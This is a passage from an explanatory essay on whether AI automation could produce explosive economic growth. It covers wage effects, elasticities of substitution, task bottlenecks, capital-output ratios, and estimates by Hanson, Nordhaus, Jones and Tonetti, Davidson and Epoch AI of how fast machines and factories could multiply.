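If i and p are constant, the wage falls as fast as the price of computers, by 29% a year in Hanson's example. The rise in the interest rate delays this a little. If the rate goes from 7% to 48%, machine rents roughly double, which offsets two years of falling computer prices, but the wage then continues to fall.

If we ignore this delay, output after ten years is 90 times as large and the workforce about 2,900 times as large, almost all of it machines. Each worker, human or machine, therefore produces less than before, and the wage falls to one thirty-second of its starting level. Total human pay falls from 25% of output to about 0.01%. Hanson calls this Malthusian and notes that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive.

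People can still become much richer if they own the machines. Output per person rises 78-fold over the same ten years, so the income from a constant share of all capital would rise about as much. Owners of land or other fixed inputs would also gain, since their income grows with output. Someone who lives only on wages would lose almost all of their income. The model does not determine how many people are owners.

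Many economists would find this wage result surprising. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) prove that new technology raises the average wage if returns to scale are constant, markets are competitive, the interest rate is constant, and investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. With constant returns, labour and capital together receive all output, so if capital earns only a fixed interest rate, the gains must go to workers.

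Hanson's economy violates the first condition because part of the gain goes to whatever input is in fixed supply. With constant returns, it would violate the third condition instead, since the interest rate would keep rising. Trammell and Korinek find that in that case, wages fall if machine workers get cheaper too quickly compared with general technical progress. In Hanson's notation, wages rise only if a is greater than β·p. If β is 0.65 and general technology improves by 1% a year, wages rise only if the price of a machine worker falls by less than about 1.5% a year. Chips get cheaper much faster than that, but robot bodies might not, so pay for physical work could take longer to fall.

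Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, concludes that economic theory alone does not determine whether wages rise or fall. Even slight differences between what people and machines can do may matter. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI is 2. In that economy, 10% more AI capital lowers the rental price of AI by 4.65% and raises the wage by about 0.35%. If workers and AI were perfect substitutes, the rental price and the wage would both fall by about 0.7% under the same formulas.

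Services that only people can provide would also protect wages. In Hanson's example with an exponent of 0.05 for such work, workers at first earn more by competing with machines than by crowding into the protected jobs. Pay falls for about two and a half years, to 42% of its starting level. By then the richer economy spends so much on human services that those jobs pay more than it costs to rent a machine. Pay then rises by about 30% a year and returns to its starting level after another three years.

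## Substitutes, complements and bottlenecks

Hanson's results depend on the assumptions that machine workers can replace people perfectly and that every other pair of inputs has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. The second assumption follows from his use of a Cobb-Douglas production function. With an elasticity of one, an input that becomes a thousand times cheaper keeps the same share of spending. If the elasticity is even a little above one, cheap computation can make growth rise without limit. If it is below one, even free computation raises output only by a fixed amount, and growth then depends on the inputs that have not become cheap.

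### How the elasticity changes growth

Suppose computation becomes half as expensive relative to labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5, firms use 1.4 times as much computation per worker, so their spending on it falls by 29% relative to wages. If σ is 1, they use twice as much, and spending relative to wages stays the same. If σ is 2, they use four times as much, and spending relative to wages doubles.

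The standard formula for this behaviour is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = (a × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here C is computation, L is everything else, and a is a weight between zero and one. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas form. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the first term approaches zero as computation grows, and output approaches a ceiling that depends only on L. The next table shows output when both inputs have equal weight and L is constant.

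| Amount of computation | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 17 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 96 | 266 |
| No limit | 2 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Computation's share of income at 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 80% | 97% |

The rest of the table follows from the last row, because output growth is an average of the two inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of income. Suppose computation grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year and everything else at 1%. Output at first grows by 25.5% a year whatever the elasticity σ. Ten years later, growth is still 25.5% if σ is 1, but it has risen to 46% if σ is 2 and fallen to 1.4% if σ is 0.5.

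### Substitution in production and in consumption

Nordhaus put this mechanism into a growth model with two inputs: labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and information capital, which becomes more productive every year and which people buy with part of the economy's output. His central result is that growth can rise without limit only if information is an elastic substitute for the other inputs, meaning σ is above one. If σ is exactly one, growth settles at a constant rate, which is 4.3% a year when capital receives 30% of income, labour is constant and capital's productivity rises by 10% a year. If σ is below one, output per person eventually stops growing.

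When σ is above one, capital's share of income approaches 100%, and the growth rate approaches

g = h + s × Y/K

where h is the yearly rise in capital's productivity, s is the share of output that people save, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Y/K itself grows at the rate h, so the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose h is 10%, and saving adds another 10% to the capital stock this year. Growth is then 20%. In seven years, each unit of capital produces twice as much, so the same saving rate adds 20% to the stock and growth is 30%. After another seven years, growth is 50%.

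Nordhaus found this result surprising enough to check with a simulation. He kept labour constant, let capital's productivity rise by 10% a year and set σ at 1.25. Growth passed 20% a year once capital received more than about 80% of income, and it exceeded 200% a year, the top of his chart, after roughly 70 years.

The long delay comes from an elasticity only slightly above one. At σ = 1.25, ten times as much effective capital per worker multiplies the ratio of capital's income to labour's by only 1.6. For capital's share of income to rise from 30% to 80%, effective capital per worker has to increase about 70,000-fold, compared with 87-fold at σ = 2. The simulation also applies the 10% improvement to all capital. Chips have improved much faster than that, but they are a small part of the capital stock.

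Wages rise in this model but fall in Hanson's. With constant labour and σ = 1.25, the wage grows four fifths as fast as output, and in the simulation wage growth reached 200% a year around year 80. Nordhaus writes that capital "eventually gets virtually all the cake", but the amount labour receives keeps growing. Wages need not rise for every worker. If machines replace one group perfectly and complement another, the first group's wage falls with the price of machines while the second group's rises. In the nineteenth century, employers paid extra for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once, but adding machines eliminated that job.

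High substitution has a weaker effect in consumption than in production. Suppose people buy two goods, computing and haircuts, and spend equally on both. Productivity rises by 10% a year in computing and 1% in haircutting, so total consumption grows by 5.5% a year at first. If consumers readily replace haircuts with computing, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.5, growth rises to 8.1% after 30 years and 9.4% after 60. It can never exceed 10%, because it is a weighted average of the two productivity growth rates. Growth has no such limit in the production case, because information capital helps to produce more information capital.

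If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, growth falls to 2.9% after 30 years and 1.6% after 60. Haircuts take up more and more of the budget because they hardly get cheaper. This is the cost disease that William Baumol described in 1967. Farming and manufacturing have become much more productive but shrunk as shares of the economy, while services that are hard to improve have expanded.

Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012 and found a mild form of Baumol's cost disease. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, but this slowed total growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods such as telecommunications and internet services, by contrast, gained share as their prices fell, though the pattern was not consistent across the six sectors in that group.

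### When some tasks still need people

A single elasticity between computers and labour hides the way automation usually happens, which is one task at a time. Economists therefore apply the CES formula to tasks:

Y = (average over all tasks of y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y is the output of one task, and σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. A machine can replace a person completely within a task, but the tasks themselves complement each other if σ is below one, as in a car factory where extra engines cannot make up for missing wheels.

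Suppose people do a share n of all tasks (n no longer stands for population growth) and machines do the others at no cost. The terms for the machine tasks vanish from the formula. If the L workers spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each task gets L/n of them, and

Y = (n × (L/n)^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × n^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5, output is L/n². If computation becomes free for half of all tasks, output rises fourfold. It doubles once because those tasks no longer hold production back, and again because the displaced workers move to the other half, doubling the number of people there. If those workers cannot do the remaining tasks, only the first doubling happens. The table shows the total rise in output, with the rise when nobody can move in brackets.

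| Share of tasks still human | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 (1.3) | 4 (2) | 32 (16) |
| 10% | 27 (2.7) | 100 (10) | 100,000 (10,000) |
| 5% | 72 (3.6) | 400 (20) | 3.2 million (160,000) |
| 1% | 720 (7.2) | 10,000 (100) | 10 billion (100 million) |

These gains happen only once. After computation has become free for half of the tasks, making it better or more plentiful adds nothing, and output grows only as fast as the workforce. For growth to continue, the human share has to keep shrinking:

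growth of output = growth of the workforce + (yearly fall in n) / (1 − σ)

With σ = 0.5 and a constant workforce, output grows about 10% a year if the human share, n, falls each year by 5% of its current value. At that rate, a human share of 50% would drop to 11% over 30 years. For growth of 30% a year, n would have to halve about every five years. With σ = 0.3, it would have to halve in less than four years.

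*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models an economy in which machines are not free. Capital's share of income rises when machines take over more tasks. But as people accumulate machines, the output of the machine tasks gets cheaper, and since σ is below one, those tasks' share of income falls. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the two effects balance, growth is steady, and in one example capital's share levels off at about one third.

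Labour then keeps two thirds of all income while doing a share of tasks that shrinks towards zero. The tasks people still do become expensive because they are, as Aghion and colleagues put it, "essential and yet hard to improve". This could explain why growth and the labour share both stayed fairly steady for most of the twentieth century while automation continued. A stable labour share is therefore poor evidence that machines have taken over little work.

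### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast the share of tasks done by humans has shrunk. For each sector, they had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one in every decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The human share therefore fell by about 1.7% a year. With σ = 0.3, the value in their March 2026 draft, the growth equation converts this decline into growth of 2.4% a year, close to the 2.3% a year by which they find that labour became more effective.

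They also calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks machines already did in 1950 would have become cheaper and cheaper until they hardly mattered, while people did everything else at about the same speed as before. So growth has come mostly from giving machines new tasks, rather than from making them better at old ones.

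These results rely heavily on a language model's estimates of past automation. In the baseline, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the gap drops to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti define cognitive work as anything a remote worker could do with a computer, and they value it at a third of GDP. In their example, output would rise by only 18% if machines did all of this work in unlimited amounts and for free. Free software would raise output by less than 1%.

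The 18% gain assumes that nothing else changes, so it is a poor guide to the long run. Cognitive work accounts for half of all labour by pay, so the people who used to do it could double the labour in the remaining human tasks, provided they were equally good at them. That would raise the gain to about 48%. If the stock of other capital then grew in line with output, output would end up 2.7 times as high as before, the figure in the table for a human share of half. That is growth of 10% a year if it takes ten years, and a little more than 3% a year if it takes thirty. Much therefore depends on whether, and how soon, cognitive workers such as accountants can move into jobs such as electrical work.

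Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, letting automation speed up research as well as production. In one version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in American business as a whole. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. In the other version, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to a low rate that depends on how fast people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

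Even in the slow version of the model, growth eventually reaches 19% a year if the human share shrinks towards zero without ever getting there, though this takes far longer than a century. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, which used σ = 0.5 and differed in some other parameter values, growth exploded in the same case. That draft, like the revision, predicted slow growth over the next few decades.

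### Estimates of the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 in January to 0.3 in March. By July they were using 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones. The January draft put the gain from free cognitive work at 50%, compared with 18% in March. At σ = 0.75, output would more than triple. Published estimates do not narrow the range enough to choose between such different outcomes:

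| What the estimate covers | Elasticity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour, average of many studies | 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti |
| Capital and labour, two recent studies | 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7 | Jones and Tonetti |
| Capital and labour, whole economy | about 1 | Nordhaus |
| Information capital and other inputs | above 1, but possibly below 1 for equipment since 2000 | Nordhaus |
| Tasks or occupations | from below 1 to above 1 | Korinek and colleagues |

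*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It traces this common choice to a single study of three broad groups of occupations.

The studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that machines already do, and also give them some tasks that people used to do. An estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour includes both responses. The σ in the task formula includes only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates for capital and labour as an upper limit for σ. The argument is sound, but it does not show how far below the limit σ lies. The results also depend on how finely a study divides the economy, since two brands of robot replace each other far more easily than farming replaces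 medicine.

Substitution and automation are also hard to separate in the data. If capital's share of income rises as machines get cheaper, the elasticity of substitution may be above one, or it may be well below one while machines take over new tasks fast enough to offset the effect. Both explanations fit the same history, but they predict opposite results if automation slows. The estimates also come from an economy in which people still did much of the work, and nobody has observed how tasks substitute for each other when most of them are nearly free.

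The most direct evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. Jones and Tonetti report that in American private business this share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers have become vastly more powerful. An elasticity below one would produce this decline. However, their data predate the 2026 surge in AI spending, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year. Spending could grow while computation gets cheaper because computers are a substitute for other inputs, because they have just become able to do new tasks, or because investors are too optimistic.

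### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five conditions that they think must all hold for AI to bring double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years. They consider this extremely unlikely and have bet against US growth of 15% or more. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, although they expect AI's abilities to keep advancing very fast.

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy. In the task formula with σ = 0.5, growth of 10% a year requires the human share to fall by about 5% a year, almost three times as fast as Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the past.
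2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce. This fails if they also want goods that need scarce materials, messy jobs that machines cannot fully do, or services whose value lies partly in the person who provides them.
3. Someone can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value. Jones makes a related point about weak links, which slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because damage to one link can stop the whole chain.
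5. AI automates research, and technology itself improves explosively.

The fifth condition does not seem necessary over such a short period. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year, even though faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity. The third and fourth conditions matter mainly because they could interrupt a boom already under way. The argument depends mostly on the first two conditions, how fast n falls and how low σ is.

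Fast automation can temporarily make up for a low elasticity. In the economic model that Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though 30% growth requires automating 50% to 70% of them. The task formula gives a similar result. With σ = 0.5, free machines on 30% of tasks double output, so growth is about 20% a year if the change takes four years. Moll and Imas could therefore be right that the economy is full of bottlenecks but wrong about double-digit growth, though only if automation is very fast.

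### Whether the bottlenecks last

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to bottlenecks, which economists consider a serious constraint. The most common reply is that machines will take over the bottleneck tasks too.

Bayesian Investor argues, against Jones and Tonetti, that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once the scarce tasks no longer need people. The post predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at the time. It also points out that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of general-purpose AI.

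The date looks optimistic because most humanoid robots were still slow and unreliable in 2026. But the reply does not depend on that date, and Jones and Tonetti agree with its logic. In their simulations, growth explodes once machines can do every task. They disagree with Bayesian Investor mainly about when, or whether, that happens.

People may keep doing some tasks without slowing down the rest. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include caring for a patient with dementia at night, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor answers that nobody needs these to build more factories. That is true, but GDP counts whatever people spend money on. Suppose human services make up 20% of spending and never become more productive, while the output of everything else grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year. Total growth starts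 at 40%. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, total growth falls to 12% after five years and 1% after ten, because spending shifts almost entirely to human services. Factory output is still growing by 50% a year. Bayesian Investor could therefore be right about physical production, and Jones and Tonetti about measured growth.

Human supervision could be a bottleneck that is harder to remove. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking the work of machines is the ultimate weak link, so that even if AI did 99% of the work, the last 1% would prevent a growth explosion. The task formula also implies that output would stay finite. But with σ = 0.5 and a human share of 1%, output could still rise 100-fold if only the existing checkers do the job, and 10,000-fold if everyone becomes a checker. Growth could therefore be very fast for decades before output reached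 its limit.

Firms also have a reason to work on bottlenecks, because whatever holds up production becomes expensive. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines learn tasks from data. If tasks are poor enough substitutes for each other, firms put extra capital into the tasks with little data, and machines eventually take over every task. Automation then outweighs Baumol's cost disease, and all income goes to capital. But this result concerns the distant future and depends on machines being able to learn every task from data. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

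Another reply is that elasticities of substitution rise as firms reorganise production. However cheap robots become, a warehouse designed for people may need a person at every shelf until it is redesigned for robots, when it may need almost nobody. Nordhaus sees no reason why the elasticity between capital and labour should be constant, and finds that it appears to be higher in recent years than before. Such changes can be abrupt. He notes that an airline going from two pilots per plane to one doubles each pilot's productivity, but going from one to none removes the human limit.

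This reply deserves some weight, because an elasticity estimated from today's factories and offices describes production methods that firms chose when only people could do many tasks. But most of the change would have to come from redesigning workplaces, which takes time and investment. Unless σ reaches one, reorganisation only makes the one-time gain larger. At a human share of 10%, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the total gain from 27-fold to 100-fold, but growth still stops when the human share stops falling.

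New kinds of work could also keep the human share from falling. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have proposed that innovation creates complex new tasks for people while machines take over old ones, so the balance between human and machine work can stay constant. Nordhaus adds that by the time AI has mastered the tasks of 2016, there will be many new ones. New tasks have protected human work so far because each one needed people until someone built a machine for it. A general-purpose AI that could learn a new task as quickly as a person would remove that delay.

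## How quickly machines and factories can multiply

If machines did every task, including building more machines, the number of people would no longer limit growth. The limit would be how long the existing machines, factories and power stations take to build a second set of the same size.

### Growth when capital does everything

Suppose output Y is proportional to capital K, so that twice as many machines produce twice as much. People invest a share s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. The capital stock then grows by sY − δK a year. Dividing by K gives its growth rate, which is also the growth rate of output:

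g = s × Y/K − δ

Economists usually quote the capital–output ratio, K/Y, which is the inverse of Y/K. A ratio of 3 means the capital stock is worth three years of output. If people save 30% of output, K/Y is 3 and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 0.3/3 − 0.05 = 5% a year and the economy doubles every 14 years. If they save half, K/Y is 1 and 10% wears out, growth is 40% a year and the economy doubles every 21 months.

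| Share of output saved | K/Y | Capital that wears out each year | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 5% | 5% | 14 years |
| 50% | 3 | 5% | 12% | 6 years |
| 100% | 3 | 5% | 28% | 2.4 years |
| 30% | 1 | 10% | 20% | 3.5 years |
| 50% | 1 | 10% | 40% | 21 months |
| 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 190% | 4 months |

Saving more shortens the doubling time only up to a point. With a capital-output ratio (K/Y) of 3, an economy that consumed nothing at all would still take 2.4 years to double. To double in a few months, an economy needs capital that produces output equal to its own value in a few months.

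American capital is far from that. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at about $70 trillion in 2019, when output was $20 trillion, so K/Y was 3.5 even with 180 million people working alongside the machines. An all-capital economy would also have to build its workers, and K/Y would depend on their cost. In their model, the ratio is about 3.3 if a machine worker costs $150,000 and 0.66 if it costs $15,000.

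### Cheap chips and expensive robots

If the price of all capital halved, the same savings would buy twice as much, so the term s × Y/K would double. The economy that doubled every 21 months would then double every nine months.

Cheaper chips alone shorten the doubling time much less, because machines also need buildings, electricity and robot bodies. Suppose chips make up 10% of the cost of capital. If the economy must combine chips with other capital in fixed proportions, even free chips would cut the cost of capital by only a tenth, and the doubling time would fall from 21 months to 18. If extra chips can replace other capital, with an elasticity of substitution of one, a thousandfold fall in chip prices would cut the doubling time to nine months.

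The figure of $15,000 for a machine worker covers only the computing. An industrial robot system, such as one for spot welding, costs around $100,000, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. If every machine worker needed one, growth at a saving rate of 20% would drop from 30% a year to 7%, and making the chips free would raise it only to 8%. These growth rates are too pessimistic for an economy with a lot of office work, which can be done without robots, and mass production should make robots cheaper. But once computing costs much less than the rest of the machine, further progress in chips hardly speeds up growth.

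*The Industrial Explosion*, a paper on automated industry, guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chips and a year or less for AI algorithms. If each doubling halves the cost, a four-year doubling time means prices fall by 16% a year, slightly less than the roughly 17% required for explosive growth in Hanson's equation.

### Fast growth without automated research

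The all-capital formula contains no technical progress. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research. They interpret output per unit of capital as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If machines can replace the people who operate them, output can keep growing exponentially even if that number never rises.

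If the number improves, growth accelerates. In one example, robots double in number in the first year and triple in the second. If the pattern continued, they would multiply eightfold in the seventh year, doubling every four months on average. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates this doubling time from the generation time, which is how long one round of copying takes. A process that quadruples with each two-second generation has the same doubling time as one that doubles with each one-second generation. The doubling time can shrink towards zero while each generation of robots still takes a year, but output reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks too. Hyperbolic growth would therefore need factories that take less and less time to build.

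Firms could start building machine workers long before growth became fast. The United States has about $390,000 of capital per worker. If capital receives 30% of income, then in Trammell and Korinek's model a machine worker is worth building once it costs less than about $900,000, ignoring wear and running costs. But accumulating machines at that price, with a saving rate of 20%, would produce growth of less than 2% a year. Growth of 30% a year would require a price of about $15,000. Large orders for robots would therefore not be enough to show that explosive growth had begun.

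Machines might also multiply much faster than consumption grows. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without labour, while consumer goods still take both capital and labour. If capital's exponent in the production of consumer goods is 0.3 and the stock of machines grows by 40% a year, consumption grows by 12% a year and workers keep 70% of the income from those goods. The result requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be exactly one, so Trammell and Korinek treat it as a special case.

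The Foundation for American Innovation objects that models of this kind depend on output doubling whenever the capital stock doubles. If output rises by even slightly less, Y/K declines as capital accumulates and growth eventually fades. That is true, but only strongly diminishing returns rule out a long boom. If doubling capital raises output by 93% in the economy that starts out growing by 40% a year, growth is still 25% after capital has doubled ten times. If it raises output by only 74%, growth is down to 3% by then.

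The Foundation also doubts that owners could keep reinvesting their income in more capital, because somebody must eventually consume what that capital produces. It compares the result to China's empty cities. This is a reason to doubt very high saving rates, but an economy that saves half its output still consumes the other half.

### Davidson's report

Davidson argues that AI workers could restart the feedback Kremer described, because more output would pay for more AI workers, who would have more ideas. Models designed to explain the twentieth century's steady growth support this argument, because they typically produce explosive growth once capital can replace labour.

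In a survey of experts about growth up to 2100, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year. Davidson gives this limited weight because the organisers showed participants data only from the twentieth century, and the respondents rated their own expertise at about six out of ten.

Davidson argues that a lack of precedent does not rule out growth of 30% a year, since 0.3% was unprecedented around 1400, as was 3% shortly after 1900. China averaged 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, although it was catching up with richer countries, which is easier than growing at the frontier. Individual businesses sometimes grow by 30% a year. Regulation, mining, slow experiments and the time people need to adjust could all hold an economy back, but removing these obstacles would bring huge rewards, and only one country would need to do so.

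Davidson finds other objections harder to dismiss. In 2021 no part of the economy showed signs that explosive growth was near, which he took as evidence against it in the following 20 years. He puts the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%. If AI robots can do all human work more cheaply, he thinks the probability of explosive growth is more than one third. Combining these estimates gives a probability of more than 10% for explosive growth this century. Without such AI, he expects economic growth to slow as population growth does.

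### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident. They consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century. By this they mean a probability of 33% to 66%, and they call anything below 20% unreasonably low. They also estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent it:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
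|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or physical capital cannot expand fast enough | 10–33% |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to deploy widely | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research becomes much harder | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
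| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them applied would be only 24%, using the middle of each range. Erdil and Besiroglu give a higher chance because they expect the objections to succeed or fail together. If many AI systems working in parallel are good at getting around one bottleneck, they are probably good at getting around the others. This is plausible for engineering problems but less so for regulation, since very capable AI could also frighten governments into stricter rules.

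On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu point to England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery, but smugglers got both out. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. The English example is weak evidence, however, because those laws tried to keep foreigners from using the machines. Domestic rules that reserve some tasks for people, such as a ban on unsupervised AI in hospitals or courts, should be easier to enforce.

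### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, models how investors and workers respond while automation is still under way, which a single formula cannot do. In the model, spending on chips and research raises the supply of effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware. This supply determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. Digital workers, people and other capital together produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Expanding the stock of chips or other capital quickly costs extra. Users can also add a fixed input such as land.

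The default run of Epoch AI's model assumes a single central planner who knows how much automation a given amount of computation will bring and invests to maximize consumption over time. It predicts world growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. The IMF projects 3.4%. According to the model, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. The Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was $500 billion.

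Epoch AI then added three sources of friction. In the first, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it. In the second, investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. In the third, workers who lose their tasks never move to others. The first two cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

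The simulation is therefore fairly good evidence that cautious investors and displaced workers would not prevent a boom if full automation arrived, but it provides little evidence about when the boom would come. Even the cautious investors in the model spend many times what real investors do, and Epoch AI cannot fully explain the gap. Perhaps the world invests too little, but the model also leaves out the robotics that physical work requires and the time firms need to adopt new technology, and both omissions make its boom come too early.

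### Waiting for factories

In Hanson's equation, a delay between paying for a machine and receiving it did not change the steady growth rate, because falling prices set the pace. When machines build machines, every delay postpones the next generation as well. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting investment adjust gradually to savings. If growth would be G without delays, and η is one divided by the average delay in years, then

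g = (η/2) × (√(1 + 4G/η) − 1)

Their conclusion that such delays would not prevent an explosion is reasonable for growth near 30%, but delays matter much more when machines could otherwise multiply very fast. This table uses an average delay of two years and ignores wear:

| Growth rate without delay | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with delay |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21 months | 2.6 years |
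| 200% | 4 months | 11 months |
| 1,000% | 25 days | 4 months |

Actual construction times are about this long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates one to three years for a power station or high-tech factory, not counting permits. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months, which is exceptionally fast. If automated factories working at full capacity could build as many new factories as already existed in two years, but used only three quarters of their capacity for this, their number would double every 2.5 years. The surge in chip rents in 2026 illustrates that even customers with plenty of money have to wait for suppliers to expand.

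Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is more optimistic. Binder estimates that American industry could reproduce itself, doubling roughly every year, if labour were free. The estimate uses input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a Forethought interview about this work, says the estimate holds even with heavy regulation.

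In the all-capital formula, if half of output is saved and 10% of capital wears out each year, capital must produce 1.6 times its own value annually for the economy to double every year. The figure for the whole American economy is 0.29, partly because much of its capital is houses and roads, which automated industry could largely do without. Builders in a fast-growing economy would also prefer cheap, disposable buildings. But if every project took two years, an economy that doubled annually would have to start projects each year worth 2.8 times its existing capital. Yearly doubling is therefore plausible only if most construction takes months.

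### How fast robots could multiply

The same 2025 paper that estimates construction times also calculates how soon a robot could earn the price of another. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. Because the robot can work about five times as many hours, its work is worth $250,000 a year. Running it costs $25,000 a year, so it pays for itself in less than six months. If its owner spends all the proceeds on more robots, their number doubles at least that often.

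The calculation assumes that the robot works as fast and as well as a person. At a quarter of human speed, about the speed of Aitu's robots, it would earn about $37,500 a year after running costs and take nearly three years to pay for itself. The return would also fall as robots became common and wages dropped. And turning the profit into more robots would still require someone to make the motors, gears and batteries.

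*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts production of humanoid robots at perhaps 10,000 a year and considers an increase to one billion a year, about ten times the world's car production. That increase requires nearly 17 doublings, which would take about 17 years if production doubled every year and about eight if it doubled every six months. If costs fell by 20% each time cumulative production doubled, as they have for solar panels, a $100,000 robot would eventually cost about $2,500. Robot costs may fall more slowly, because solar panels are simple products with no moving parts.

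Physical output could rise before there are many robots. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that AI could direct human workers, making each worker about twice as productive and organisations about three times as effective, while twice as many people did manual work. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold, or 26% a year if spread over ten years. The three factors are rough guesses, and the gain happens only once.

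### Fruit flies and doubling times of weeks

Some living things reproduce far faster than any factory. Under ideal conditions, duckweed can double its total mass in less than two days, and one species of bacterium can do so in less than ten minutes. Even fruit flies, which have brains, digestive systems and limbs that can handle objects, can double their total mass in less than a week. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that industry might double in days or weeks if engineers could build useful robots that copied themselves as quickly. Davidson uses fast-growing organisms to support a more modest claim, that nothing in physics stops a complex system from growing by 30% a year.

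The modest claim is sound, but the argument for doubling times of weeks is much weaker. Laboratory flies live on food that already contains the sugars and proteins they need, whereas an industrial economy must extract metal from rock and refine it. Flies are also tiny, and large animals usually take much longer to reproduce. Elephants need many years. Finally, a fly only has to make another fly, while a robot economy has to reproduce its mines, chip factories and power grid, and it can double no faster than the slowest essential part.

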